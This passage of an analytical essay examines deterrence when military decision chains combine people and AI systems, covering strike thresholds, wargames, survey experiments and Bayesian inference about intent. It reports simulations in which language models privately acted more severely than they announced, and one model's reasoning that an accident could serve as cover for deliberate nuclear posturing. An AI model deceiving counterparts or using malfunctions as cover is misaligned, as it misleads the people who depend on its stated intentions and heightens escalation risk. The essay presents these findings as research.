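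But this advantage holds only within a single system. Suppose State A's coastal missiles use the navy's threshold of 0.75, while its patrol aircraft use another contractor's software with a threshold of 0.9. Both systems estimate a 0.8 probability that the same ships are hostile, so the missile system recommends a strike and the aircraft system recommends waiting. Each system is consistent, but their thresholds reflect different judgments of how bad a needless strike would be. If a given mistake would be equally harmful whichever system made it, no single set of preferences can explain both recommendations.

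Checking consistency also takes time and authority. In the first example, State A could have asked all three participants about the strike before firing. It would have found that a majority accepted each premise but a majority rejected the conclusion. Software can detect such a conflict, but somebody still has to decide whether to override the objections to the strike or reconsider one of the premises. Ministers meeting in one room may notice the conflict without a formal rule, because one of them can point out that hardly anyone present wants to attack, but people who settle the premises separately may not notice it.

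Amadae, who objects to counting computers as rational actors, also criticises the theory for leaving out people's commitments to one another. This omission matters even under the as-if defence, because commitments can affect behaviour. Ministers who have promised one another not to fire first may refuse a strike that the software scores highest.

### When the as-if treatment survives

The examples suggest four conditions under which an outsider can treat a mixed chain as one rational actor:

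- One ranking settles every choice among the available options. It may be a leader's ranking, one that designers have built into software, or one that a group has agreed on, but different parts of the chain can't use conflicting rankings for different pairs of options.
- The outsider knows which options the chain considered, or the chain always considers all of them.
- Before the forces act, someone compares the proposed action with the judgments behind it and has the time and authority to resolve a conflict.
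- The procedure stays the same for as long as the prediction has to hold. A new language model, a different threshold or a change in the order of the stages can alter the action while every person in the chain wants and believes the same things as before.

A chain that fails one of these conditions can still be predictable if its participants agree. If everyone in State A thinks a strike would be a disaster, and the software also ranks it last, the order of the comparisons makes no difference. This may be one reason deterrence theory works best on the largest questions, since hardly anyone in a government wants a nuclear war. The conditions matter more in ambiguous incidents that divide the participants, such as the approach of warships that may only be on patrol.

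State A could test its own chain by running the same crisis exercise several times with the same facts and people, changing only the order of the stages or the options on the screen. If the chain's action changed, treating the chain as one rational actor would be unsafe in that kind of crisis, at least for an outsider who didn't know that the order or options had changed. State B can't run these exercises, and it may see only one action before it has to respond.

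## Whose calculation must an adversary influence?

State B can't see inside State A's decision chain, but it wants to stop State A from firing on State B's ships. Suppose it threatens to bomb State A's ports if the ships are attacked. If State A were a single decision-maker, State B would only need to ask whether the threat was painful and credible enough. When the chain is divided between people and AI systems, State B also has to work out which person or machine will receive the threat, and whether that recipient can still change what happens.

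| Target | How a threat could reach it | When it has to arrive | What it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political leader | Public statement, envoy or hotline | Before the encounter, or during a slow crisis | Whether the system is on, and who may approve a strike |
| Approver | Radio warning, or a briefing from her superiors | Before her 90 seconds run out | Her answer to one recommendation |
| Officials who set thresholds and predelegate authority | Published doctrine, military talks or exercises | When they write or revise the rules, perhaps years ahead | Every recommendation, and what happens if nobody responds |
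| Designers and suppliers | Sanctions or lost customers | During development, or when a contract comes up for renewal | The training data, the menu of options, or whether the system exists |
| The model | Text or sensor data that it processes | Whenever it takes in new information | Its estimate or ranking |

A threat made this morning can still influence the officer, but she controls only one strike. The threshold affects every strike, but the officials who chose it may have done so two years ago, too early for the threat to influence their choice.

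### Early and late threats

Suppose State B's ships approach the island many times, and State A's system recommends a strike in half of these encounters. The officer vetoes 10 percent of the recommendations, so 45 percent of the encounters end in a strike. State B could make its threat during a crisis, when only the officer can still react, or earlier, while State A's planners are choosing the threshold.

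| Threat | System recommends a strike | Officer vetoes | Encounters that end in a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| Late, heard by the officer | 50% | 30% | 35% |
| Early, heard by the planners | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| Both | 20% | 30% | 14% |

The late threat triples the officer's vetoes but still leaves nearly twice as many strikes as the early threat. To match the early threat, she would have to veto 64 percent of the recommendations, which is impossible if, as in the earlier example, she defers to the machine in 60 percent of the cases where she disagrees with it. Even if she disagreed with every recommended strike, she would veto only 40 percent of them, and 30 percent of the encounters would still end in a strike.

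The table assumes that the officer vetoes the same share of recommendations after the planners become more cautious. The planners would probably cut the weakest recommendations, including some that she would have vetoed anyway. But even if she approved every remaining recommendation, strikes would follow in only 20 percent of encounters.

An early threat can be less effective than a late one. Planners who hear a vague warning in peacetime may hardly believe it and reduce the recommendations only from 50 to 45 percent. Strikes would then follow in about 40 percent of encounters, more than after the late threat.

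Planners who do take the threat seriously can build it into the threshold. A strike now has a further expected cost, R, because State B may retaliate whether or not its ships were hostile. With p again the probability that they are hostile, the rule for recommending a strike becomes

p × cost of failing to stop an attack > (1 − p) × cost of a needless strike + R

State A's planners treated failing to stop an attack as a loss of 1 unit and a needless strike as a loss of 3. The system therefore advises a strike only when the probability of hostility is above (3 + R) ÷ 4, where R is the expected loss from retaliation. With no threat of retaliation, this threshold is 0.75. If the planners see an even chance of retaliation that would cause a loss of 0.8 units, R is 0.4 and the threshold rises to 0.85, so the system would advise waiting at a probability of 0.8. If R reached 1, it would never advise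 a strike. But once the planners have fixed the threshold, nothing State B says during the crisis will change it.

State B can also affect the officer's decision without changing how much harm she expects. If its ships approach at half the usual speed, she might have three minutes instead of 90 seconds, and she would finish checking the recommendation more often.

### Aiming at the leader

A political leader can change more in a crisis than the officer can. The leader can switch the system off, require approval from someone more senior, or order a different response, if the order arrives before the missiles fire.

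Experienced officials seem to concentrate on other leaders by habit. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two crisis games that the think tank ran in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players represented Green State, a nuclear power whose ally was in a territorial dispute with Purple State, another nuclear power. The researchers scripted Purple State to escalate in every round and randomly divided the players into two groups. One group received intelligence about how far Purple State had adopted AI, while the other knew that Purple State had AI but not how it used the technology.

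In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 covering diplomacy, information, military action and economic pressure. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups in the kinds of response they chose or how forceful those responses were. Players who knew about Purple State's AI still treated the crisis as a contest between human leaders, and talked mostly about how to get clear messages to those leaders through diplomats. Players in the other group wanted even more diplomatic contact because they didn't know what the rival's software might do.

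With so few players, though, the games could have detected only a very large difference. Suppose 4 of 14 players in one group and 8 of 14 in the other had chosen a military response. By a standard test, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so the researchers would have had to report no significant difference. There are signs of a difference in the first-round choices. The group that knew about the AI chose the mildest responses 10 times and the other group only 4 times. The group that didn't know chose a middling level of force 60 percent of the time, often to probe Purple State's abilities, compared with 36 percent for the group that knew.

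The groups did differ significantly in the third round, after Purple State had launched widespread conventional strikes. Players who knew about the AI responded with limited strikes, and some said they were signalling to Purple State's algorithms as well as its leaders. The others struck harder, though still below the nuclear threshold, hoping force would make up for what they didn't know. If this result holds up, a state that hides how its chain works may provoke the escalation it fears. But it is one significant result among several tests on a small sample, and CSIS calls for more players, including more from outside the United States.

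The games show whom experts try to influence, but not whether those targets can be influenced, because Purple State followed its script whatever the players said. The players might have been addressing the wrong target without finding out.

Horowitz gives a reason to think that leaders will remain the right target, at least for nuclear deterrence. His argument depends on second-strike forces, the weapons a state expects to survive a nuclear attack and use in retaliation. A government that trusts its submarines to survive can wait, so it gains little from software that reacts in seconds but might make a terrible mistake. He expects the most dangerous uses of AI from vulnerable nuclear powers, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, because a government has more reason to accept that risk if it fears losing its arsenal in the first hour. He adds that leaders generally want to avoid limiting their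 own choices, and that armed forces want full control over weapons of mass destruction.

If he is right, leaders decide how much to delegate, and an adversary can still deter them in the ordinary way. But some threats would be counterproductive. If State B threatened State A's missile submarines or its command bunkers, State A's leader might respond by giving machines more authority.

Horowitz presents this as a tentative judgment and says that evidence will come only in the years ahead. Russia already complicates the judgment because, despite its very large nuclear arsenal, it has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed bombers and in Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone whose existence some analysts doubt. Horowitz attributes this interest to Russia's weak conventional forces, which make it depend more on nuclear ones. That is plausible, but it means that confidence in second-strike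 forces isn't the only factor. He also thinks that dictators who distrust their own soldiers may come to prefer machines, and a dictator might do so even if his missiles were safe.

The argument applies less well to State A's interceptors. A navy might let a machine fire at ships even if its government had complete confidence in its nuclear forces, because the navy has only 90 seconds to act. Horowitz himself notes that AI may speed up conventional war so much that governments fear losing before they can make a reasoned decision. That fear gives them a reason to predelegate authority, even over nuclear weapons.

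### Officials and suppliers

Officials who write the rules for a system may react to a threat by making the system more dangerous. In *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Johnson (2020) writes that a nuclear state might put its forces on higher alert, build more weapons or adopt a policy of launching as soon as it received warning of an attack if it thought an attack could destroy its command system. In the extreme case, it might delegate the launch decision to a machine in advance. Johnson and Horowitz both expect insecurity to encourage automation, though they disagree about much else.

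State B's early threat could backfire in the same way. If State A's planners expect State B to cut their communications, they may lower the threshold so that the missiles fire before the links go down. If the system then recommends a strike in 70 percent of encounters and the officer still vetoes 10 percent of those recommendations, State A would strike in 63 percent of encounters, compared with 45 percent if State B had made no threat.

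Some players in the CSIS games worried that an attack on the rival's communications would deprive its AI of new data and make the AI's advice worse. The report on the games also warns that a state that blinds a nuclear rival could set off an automatic retaliation system. So State B may do better to threaten the ports than the command network, even if State A values the network more.

Planners also need a threat they can quantify. They can infer almost nothing about R from a speech about grave consequences. If State B publishes a policy of attacking a port in response to any missile fired at its ships, they can tell which act would bring retaliation and roughly how severe it might be. However, State B has to commit itself to such a policy long before it knows what the next incident will look like.

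Designers and suppliers do their work earlier still. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) propose that governments announce in advance that they will impose penalties, such as economic sanctions, on any state that builds an automated nuclear launch system. Schwartz and Horowitz want to deter governments, but sanctions could also hurt the companies that design or supply the system. A company that expected to lose its foreign customers might refuse the contract or insist on limits.

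Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that a supplier may insist on limits and that a government may then look for another supplier. A threatened government could also bring the work in-house. State B would also find it very hard to use a threat to change the details that matter most in a crisis, such as whether the menu of options includes a warning. Pressure on suppliers therefore looks more useful for preventing a whole class of system than for changing what State A's officer sees on her screen during a crisis.

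### Can a model take a threat into account?

Whether a threat can influence a model depends on what inputs the model uses. If the software that classifies State B's ships does not use diplomatic statements, the threat to bomb the ports will not affect its estimate. State B can then influence the estimate only by changing what the sensors detect, for example by turning the ships around or switching off their targeting radars. But a language model that summarises intelligence for a leader could process text that contains the threat, which could alter its advice.

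In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) measured how much forecasts of costs and benefits affected a language model's decisions. He told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, that it led a nuclear power and asked whether it would order a military intervention, on a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely). He wrote five scenarios that resembled recent or feared wars, including a preemptive war and an attack on a self-governing island. Each scenario included seven forecasts with two possible values each, which gave 2⁷ = 128 versions per scenario and 640 in all. He ran each version 100 times.

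The average score was 35. Changing one forecast at a time moved it as follows.

| Change in the briefing | Average effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Domestic support of 65 percent instead of 25 percent | +25.6 |
| Chance of a quick victory of at least 70 percent instead of at most 30 percent | +22.9 |
| Universal instead of limited international condemnation | −8.9 |
| At least 10,000 deaths among its own troops instead of at most 1,000 | −7.6 |
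| Economic loss of at least 5 percent of GDP instead of at most 2 percent | −6.5 |
| At least 10,000 civilian deaths instead of at most 5,000 | −5.7 |
| Window of opportunity closing soon instead of stable for a year | +1.1 |

Costs had only a weak effect on the model. Chupilkin describes their effect as around half that of domestic support and likely victory, but in his estimates each cost had only about a fifth to two-fifths of the effect of either one. A forecast of probable failure lowered the model's score three times as much as a forecast of at least 9,000 more dead soldiers. If other models behave similarly, State B might influence an AI adviser more by showing that an attack would fail (denial) than by threatening punishment.

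The costs mattered more when the model's score for intervention was otherwise high. Together, the four costs lowered the score by about 39 points when domestic support was high and by about 18 when it was low. A score already close to zero can't fall much further, which may explain part of the difference. The result is still mildly encouraging for deterrence, because a threat has to work on a state that is tempted to act.

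Chupilkin repeated one scenario with four other models and called the results remarkably consistent, but the differences between models would matter to an adversary. Heavy military losses lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 17 points and GPT-4o's by less than 1, though GPT-4o's average score was only 2 to begin with. Claude 3.5 Sonnet even became less willing to intervene when victory was likely. State B therefore couldn't predict the effect of a threat without knowing which model State A used, and State A might replace the model before State B found out. All five models in the study are now old.

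The study is only indirect evidence about deterrence because its briefings presented the costs as analysts' forecasts and didn't link any of them to an adversary's threat. A real adviser would have to find the threat among many other messages and judge whether State B meant it. In terms of the deterrence inequality, Chupilkin varied the size of the punishment but never its probability, and deterrence often fails because the target doubts that the punishment will come.

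### Has deterrence theory stopped working?

Johnson thinks these difficulties make existing theories of deterrence inapplicable. Like Schelling, he holds that an adversary must receive and understand a threat for it to deter, and he doubts that machines can do so reliably. For example, a government may want to show that it will fight if it has to, while leaving room for both sides to back down. Software programmed to seek tactical advantage might ignore that message or classify it as preparation for an attack. He cites a RAND wargame as tentative support. If machines made the decisions on both sides, he argues, a theory built on human perception and intuition would be "effectively redundant".

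But Johnson also makes a concession that weakens this conclusion. He expects strategic decisions to remain fundamentally human for the foreseeable future, because algorithms can't reproduce commanders' subjective and changeable judgment, and he acknowledges that the debate is still largely speculative. As long as leaders make the strategic decisions, a theory about how leaders respond to threats still applies, though it may be wrong for the older reasons that Jervis, Lebow and Stein gave.

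He argues more convincingly that the line between tactical and strategic software is unclear. State A's leader might weigh State B's threat carefully but rely on a report that gives the probability of hostility as 0.95. Deterrence theory would then describe the leader's reasoning correctly but still mislead State B, which does not know the leader is relying on that figure.

The classifier can't respond to a threat, but the planners who chose its threshold could, and R in the formula above is the expected punishment. The theory can therefore apply indirectly to a machine's behaviour if people with consistent preferences set the rules and keep updating them as the threats change, but it fails when nobody revisits the rules.

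### Delegation as a commitment

Some theorists see an advantage in a machine that nobody can threaten. In the game of Chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. Schelling used this kind of reasoning to explain how a state might win a confrontation by giving up some of its freedom to choose. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) applies it to automated nuclear launch.

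A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out could destroy the state that made it. Leaders have tried to overcome this by staking their reputations on public threats or by letting junior commanders launch, but a person still has to choose to fire. A computer has no fear of retaliation unless its programmers build in some equivalent. If a government hands the decision to a computer, the adversary should be more confident that it will respond, which means a higher p in the deterrence inequality. Threatening that government would then be pointless, and the adversary's own calculation would be the only one left to influence.

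The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine. Soviet engineers developed Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation even if an American attack killed the country's leaders. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, someone first had to switch the system on. It then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then found no working communications link to the leadership, it transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. Horowitz adds that, by most accounts, Perimeter would also have fired rockets to transmit the launch order, but that researchers disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it.

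Perimeter is weak evidence for the commitment argument. It left the final choice to a person, so an attacker could still hope that he would refuse. Its builders also wanted to guarantee retaliation for a nuclear attack, which was already a fairly believable threat. And the Soviet government kept the system secret during the Cold War, though a commitment can't deter an adversary who doesn't know about it. Americans learned about it publicly only in the early 1990s. If Perimeter changed anyone's calculation, it was probably the Soviet leaders' own, because they had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning if they trusted that retaliation would follow their deaths.

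Schwartz and Horowitz tested the argument more directly in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Respondents imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. They first read a vague Russian warning to NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against the invading forces, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version of the threat, President Vladimir Putin kept control of the launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically once Russian sensors detected NATO's attack. Members of the public read only one version, while members of Parliament (MPs) read both in random order.

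| Respondents | Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely if NATO attacked? | Did automation reduce support for attacking? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes: 20% strongly opposed it, compared with 11% when Putin kept control |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | Not significantly |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No: 39.1% compared with 38.5% | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |

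Much of the effect came from making the threat explicit, which a government can do without a machine. In the first survey, 35 percent of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the vague warning, compared with 56 percent after an explicit threat of either kind. Support for using missiles or aircraft fell from 54 to 45 percent. The explicit threats also made people more hostile to Russia and more willing to raise defence spending, so a government that gained from such a threat in the short run might face a better-armed opponent later.

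The MPs' answers fit poorly with the theory that automation works by making a launch seem more likely. They saw almost no difference in likelihood but still became less willing to cross the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. The MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when nobody could reason with the machine, and therefore more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that voters would more easily forgive them for backing down when faced with something unprecedented.

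The MPs also estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO stayed within the limit, a risk that gives the target of a threat less reason to comply. With Putin in control, the MPs on average put the chance of nuclear use at about 26 percent if NATO complied and 38.5 percent if it attacked, a difference of roughly 12 points. With automation, the figures were about 28 and 39 percent, a difference of roughly 11. By the deterrence inequality, then, the automated threat gave them no more reason to comply than the one Putin controlled. The sample was small, but these figures suggest that the MPs weren't simply calculating the expected punishment.

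Members of the public thought accidents much more likely with automation, by over 13 points in the first survey. Schwartz and Horowitz think such fear could help the state making the threat, which wants the situation to seem dangerous. Whether it does depends on what people believe would reduce the danger. People who think keeping aircraft on the ground would prevent a false alarm have an extra reason to comply, but those who think the machine might launch anyway may prefer to destroy it or arm themselves.

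In their 2026 essay, Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects of automation "meaningful but modest". They also point out that a real government would struggle to prove that it had automated its launch decision, a problem the surveys avoided by telling respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat. A government wouldn't want to publish the code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. And if automation makes threats more effective, a government has an incentive to claim falsely that it has such a system. But Schwartz and Horowitz argue that even a moderate chance that the claim is true could make an adversary hesitate.

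An override presents a similar problem. Any sensible government would want to be able to stop its machine from starting a nuclear war by mistake, but an adversary can threaten a leader who has that power. The first survey described the automated system as one in which a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that statement from the second survey because a real system might include an override, and automation then did not significantly reduce support for attacking. The weaker result could be chance, but it is what one would expect if people resist a threat more readily when they suspect that someone can still call it off.

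## Can an adversary still read intent from what the state does?

Suppose State A's missiles have hit one of State B's ships. State B's government has to decide whether State A wanted a war, because the answer will help it predict what State A does next. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) treats a state's intention as roughly how it expects to act across a wide range of future situations. Governments can't observe this directly, so they infer it from what other states say and do. That was difficult even when people made every decision, and it may be harder when the strike followed from a threshold that State A's navy set two years ago.

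### Signals, indices and costs

*The Logic of Images in International Relations* (Jervis, 1970) divides evidence of a state's intent into signals and indices. A signal is a statement or act whose meaning depends on a shared understanding, such as a diplomatic note, and a dishonest state can send one as easily as an honest state can. An index is evidence that observers believe is hard to fake because it comes from the state's real abilities or aims. If State A's president says on television that the island is worth a war, he is sending a signal. If State B overhears him telling his family to leave the capital, it has an index, unless he knows that State B is listening.

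The political scientist James Fearon (1997) asked how a state could make its signals believable. It can sink costs, which means spending something it won't get back whatever happens next, as it does by mobilising its reserves. Or it can tie its hands by making it damaging to back down later, for example when a president publicly promises to defend an ally. In Fearon's model, leaders did better on average by tying their hands, although this also made war more likely.

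A signal is convincing only if a bluffer would lose more by sending it than the bluff could gain. Suppose State A can make State B's ships turn back from a disputed island by sending a ship of its own. Success is worth 10 to State A if it would fight for the island, but only 4 if it wouldn't. Sending a frigate carries an expected loss of 6, mostly because of the danger to its crew. State A would accept that loss only if it were willing to fight, so the frigate is convincing. An uncrewed ship carries an expected loss of 2, which a bluffer would also accept, so State B learns nothing from it. State A could restore the signal by sending three uncrewed ships, for a total expected loss of 6.

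Automation can also change what an index reveals. During the Cold War, an observer who saw bombers leave their main bases could usually assume that a senior officer had ordered the move. If warning software can now trigger the move, the departure is still hard to fake, but it may reveal only the software's estimate of the danger.

### What leaders and intelligence services look at

Fearon's theory suggests which evidence observers ought to use, and Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) examines which evidence they did use. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and interviewed former officials about three cases: British judgments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, the Carter administration's judgments of the Soviet Union as relations collapsed, and the second Reagan administration's judgments of the Soviet Union as the Cold War ended.

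She tested three explanations. According to the capabilities thesis, observers watch the size of an adversary's forces. According to the behaviour thesis, they watch other costly acts, such as invading a weaker country or signing an arms control treaty. If an adversary signs such a treaty, the behaviour thesis predicts that observers will change their minds at the signing, while the capabilities thesis predicts that they will do so when the adversary's forces actually shrink.

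Yarhi-Milo's own explanation, the selective attention thesis, is that leaders and intelligence services look at different evidence. Leaders rely on their existing theories and on vivid information, especially impressions from meeting the other side's leaders, even though an adversary can easily be charming whatever its intentions. Intelligence services rely on what they know best, which is usually the adversary's stock of weapons.

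The cases fitted the selective attention thesis better than either rival thesis, although two of them should have favored the rivals. Germany rearmed so quickly in the 1930s that observers had strong reason to judge Hitler by it, and Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions in the 1980s were extremely costly. Vivid information sometimes misled observers. After his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, believed that Hitler would keep his word.

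Neither habit would help State B much with an automated missile battery. Its president may have met State A's president and correctly judged him to be cautious, but his caution is a poor guide to the battery's threshold. Its intelligence service can count launchers from space, but identical launchers may run software with different thresholds.

Yarhi-Milo studied judgments of long-term political aims, formed over months or years, so her findings may not carry over to a crisis that lasts an afternoon. She also studied only Western democracies judging undemocratic rivals. She did not ask whether the leaders or the intelligence services were more often right.

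### How much does one strike reveal?

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change an estimate. Let h be the probability that State B assigned to State A being hostile, meaning that its leaders want to fight. Let a be the probability that a hostile State A would attack in a crisis like this one, and e the probability that a State A with no wish to fight would attack by error. Then

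probability of hostility after an attack = (h × a) ÷ (h × a + (1 − h) × e)

Suppose h is 0.2, a is 0.6 and e is 0.02. The probability of hostility after an attack is 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.016), or 0.88. If automation raises e to 0.15, that probability falls to 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.12), or 0.5. State A's leaders are no more or less peaceful than before, but State B now sees only even odds that the same strike came from a hostile state.

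| Probability that a non-hostile State A attacks by error | Estimate of hostility after an attack | Estimate of hostility after no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 0.005 | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Over most of this range, errors make attacks much less informative about State A's intent but have less effect on what State B can learn from restraint. Even if State A's software is fairly unreliable, a day without an attack is still some evidence that State A is peaceful. In the bottom row, a peaceful State A attacks as often as a hostile one, so State B learns nothing about intent whether or not an attack occurs.

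State B can also get the error rate wrong. Imagine 1,000 such crises in which the true error rate is 0.15. In 200 of them State A is hostile, and it attacks 120 times. In the other 800 it is not hostile, but its systems attack in error 120 times. Analysts who still assume the old rate of 0.02 will be 88 percent sure of hostility after each of the 240 attacks, and they will be wrong in half of them. If State B retaliates whenever the estimate exceeds 75 percent, it will retaliate every time. With the correct rate, the estimate would be 50 percent, and State B would hold back and look for more evidence.

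Analysts who assume a rate of 0.15 when the true rate is 0.02 make the opposite mistake. Of the 136 attacks that would occur, 120 would be deliberate, but State B would treat each one as equally likely to be accidental or deliberate.

A second attack normally makes intent clearer. If errors are independent and have a probability of 0.15, a second attack raises the estimated probability of hostile intent from 0.5 to 0.8. But the same fault may cause both attacks. If a faulty battery is as likely to fire again as a hostile government is to attack again, the estimate stays at 0.5 after the second and third attacks.

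### Seeing a plan where there isn't one

Few governments write down a value for e, but they act as if they had one, and Jervis gives reasons to think it is usually too low. He hypothesizes that states see others' behaviour as "more centralized, disciplined, and coordinated than it is". Officials know how much confusion goes into their own policies, but they see only the end product of another government's work, so they look for a rational plan behind it. Jervis cites similar findings from labour disputes, where managers and trade unionists tend to believe that headquarters controls the other side, and from the US House of Representatives, where members of each party tend to think the other party is more united.

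In the late 1880s, the United States and Germany tried to settle a quarrel over Samoa while their agents on the islands provoked each other. Each government assumed its own agents were following instructions and the other side's agents represented official policy. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both wanted to limit which targets they bombed. Both overestimated how accurately they could bomb, so neither understood what its raids looked like from the ground.

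A government that trusted its targeting software too much could repeat that mistake. State A might be sure that its missiles had hit only warships, and so read State B's anger about a sunken trawler as a pretext.

Jervis adds that a state tends to assume that harm done to it was intended, and that leaders overestimate others' hostility more often than they underestimate it. In a footnote, he says the Soviets seemed to believe that nothing was accidental. Anyone who believed that would set e at zero, and a single attack would then prove hostility, however friendly the attacker had seemed beforehand. Kennedy's advisers came close to this reasoning when they assumed that Moscow had ordered the U-2 shot down over Cuba.

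Diplomats may make the problem worse. Jervis observes that a state gets most of its information about another government from that government's foreign office, and tends to mistake the foreign office's view for the whole government's. In the 1930s, states that consulted German diplomats were often misled, because many of those diplomats didn't know Hitler's plans. An ambassador from State A who knew nothing about the navy's software could likewise promise in good faith that there would be no attack.

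Jervis supported these hypotheses with historical examples and psychological experiments but did not test them systematically. He also warned against treating every wrong reading as a bias, because the evidence often supports several interpretations equally well. Nor does he think a suspicious government should always correct itself, since it may consider an unnecessary arms race less harmful than trusting an aggressor. But a government can make that choice properly only if its estimate is sound, and Jervis suggests that leaders decide before an event what would count as evidence against their view. For example, State B's analysts could agree on an error rate for State A's missiles before the ships sail, while nobody is angry.

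### Blaming the machine

If State B learns to allow for malfunctions, a hostile State A can attack on purpose and call it a malfunction. Suppose e is 0.15 and a peaceful State A always reports its errors honestly. If a hostile State A never uses the excuse, State B can believe every report. If it uses the excuse half the time, an attack followed by a malfunction report leaves a one in three probability that State A is hostile. If it always uses the excuse, the probability is one in two, the same as after the attack but before the report.

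The excuse that a machine failed might also encourage attacks. Suppose it raises a hostile State A's chance of attacking from 0.6 to 0.9. The estimated probability that State A is hostile, given an attack, then rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so fewer people will believe peaceful states whose machines really did fail.

The excuse depends on rivals believing that the state's software is unreliable. When e is only 0.02, an attack followed by a report of malfunction still leaves the estimate at 0.88 if every hostile government makes such reports. A state that planned to use the excuse would therefore benefit if its rivals thought its systems were unreliable, although its own commanders would want them to be reliable.

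Payne built accidents into his simulated nuclear crises. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more severe. The affected model was told that this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the action. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of the games. In one case, Claude wrote in its reasoning that its own accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing".

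Payne also describes a case in which Claude repeatedly did more than it had announced. Payne considers this a deliberate strategy, but GPT-5.2 concluded that its opponent either misjudged how others would interpret its choices or couldn't control its own escalation. Mistaking a plan for a loss of control is the reverse of the error that Jervis described, and it would help an attacker.

In another game, after 18 mostly restrained turns, GPT-5.2 announced a large nuclear campaign against military targets. Payne writes in his main text that GPT-5.2 chose that campaign and that an accident turned it into all-out nuclear war, but in some footnotes he describes the all-out war as the model's choice. Its opponent, Gemini, had no way to tell whether the all-out war was deliberate or accidental.

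### Could a machine be easier to read?

Software may also make a state's behaviour more regular. It doesn't panic, and it won't do what two Soviet generals did in Cuba, who opened fire when they couldn't reach their commander. If automation cut the error rate from 0.02 to 0.005, an attack would be stronger evidence of hostility than before. State B might also learn, over many encounters, which approaches lead to a strike.

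State B could take a long time to learn the error rate. Suppose its ships pass the island repeatedly in a period when State A clearly doesn't want to fight, and no missile is ever fired in error. After 19 such passages, State B could reject an error rate of 0.15 with 95 percent confidence, because 0.85¹⁹ is just under 0.05. To reject a rate of 0.02, it would need 149 passages. A software update that State B might not know about could make all of those observations out of date. Errors may also be more common in a crisis, when ships behave in ways the developers didn't expect.

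Besides, State A may not want State B to learn the rule. If State B discovered that the missiles fire at any warship within 20 kilometres, it could keep its ships at 21 kilometres indefinitely. State A could prevent this by keeping the distance secret or changing it at random, but that would restore the uncertainty automation was supposed to remove.

A machine that behaves consistently can also be easy to predict without revealing anything about intent. A battery that fires at every ship inside the limit will fire whether State A's leaders want a war or dread one. State B can predict the strike perfectly, but its estimate of hostility stays at 0.2 afterward, as in the bottom row of the table.

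Payne's games provide some evidence on whether opponents notice regular behaviour. In 21 games with 329 turns, each model publicly announced an action every turn and privately chose one, which could differ. Across all models, the two matched about 70 percent of the time. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they announced 72 to 75 percent of the time, but Gemini only 50 percent. Claude's consistency depended heavily on how severe its action was.

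| Severity of Claude's action | As announced | Milder than announced | More severe than announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne says that Claude's opponents failed to adapt to this pattern, although they could see it in the record of earlier turns. The pattern may have been less useful to them than it looks in the table. The table groups turns by what Claude did, and a very severe action is naturally more likely to exceed its announcement than to fall short of it. An opponent instead needs to know how often a mild announcement comes before a severe action. Under Payne's rules, opponents also saw each announcement only after both sides had moved, so they couldn't use it as a warning.

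Past behaviour misled the models most when circumstances changed. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them against the other models, but it escalated sharply when there was a deadline and won 75 percent of those games. In one of them, Claude was close to victory and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

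Twenty-one games are too few for firm conclusions, and newer models have replaced all three. Payne's instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, which may have encouraged bluffing, but each model played both leaders and kept much the same style. Still, the deadline result suggests State B shouldn't assume that a model that behaved calmly in peacetime patrols will stay calm when time is short.

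### A wargame with autonomy settings

People can also use a machine's settings to send a signal. RAND tested this in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a study it calls exploratory. The game was set in a future East Asia where China, the United States and American allies such as Japan had many autonomous weapons and AI advisers. A December 2020 article from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation recounts the game move by move.

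To show resolve, players changed how much autonomy their systems had. During a joint exercise near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, the Japanese and American side set its ships' missile defences to fully autonomous. In Fearon's terms this looks like tying hands, because nobody would have to decide to fire. But China only watched the exercise, and a real crew could change such a setting back without anyone outside the ship noticing.

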